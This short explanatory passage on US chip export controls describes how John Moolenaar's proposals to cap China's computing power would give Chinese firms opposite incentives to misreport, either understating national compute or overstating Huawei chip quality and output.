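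The details of a control can influence which way a country misreports. Under John Moolenaar's original proposal to cap China's total computing power, a Chinese company that wanted more Nvidia chips would have gained from a low national figure, because that would have left more room under the cap. His later bill tied the limit to China's own best chips, so the same company would gain if officials exaggerated how good Huawei's chips were and how many Huawei could produce.
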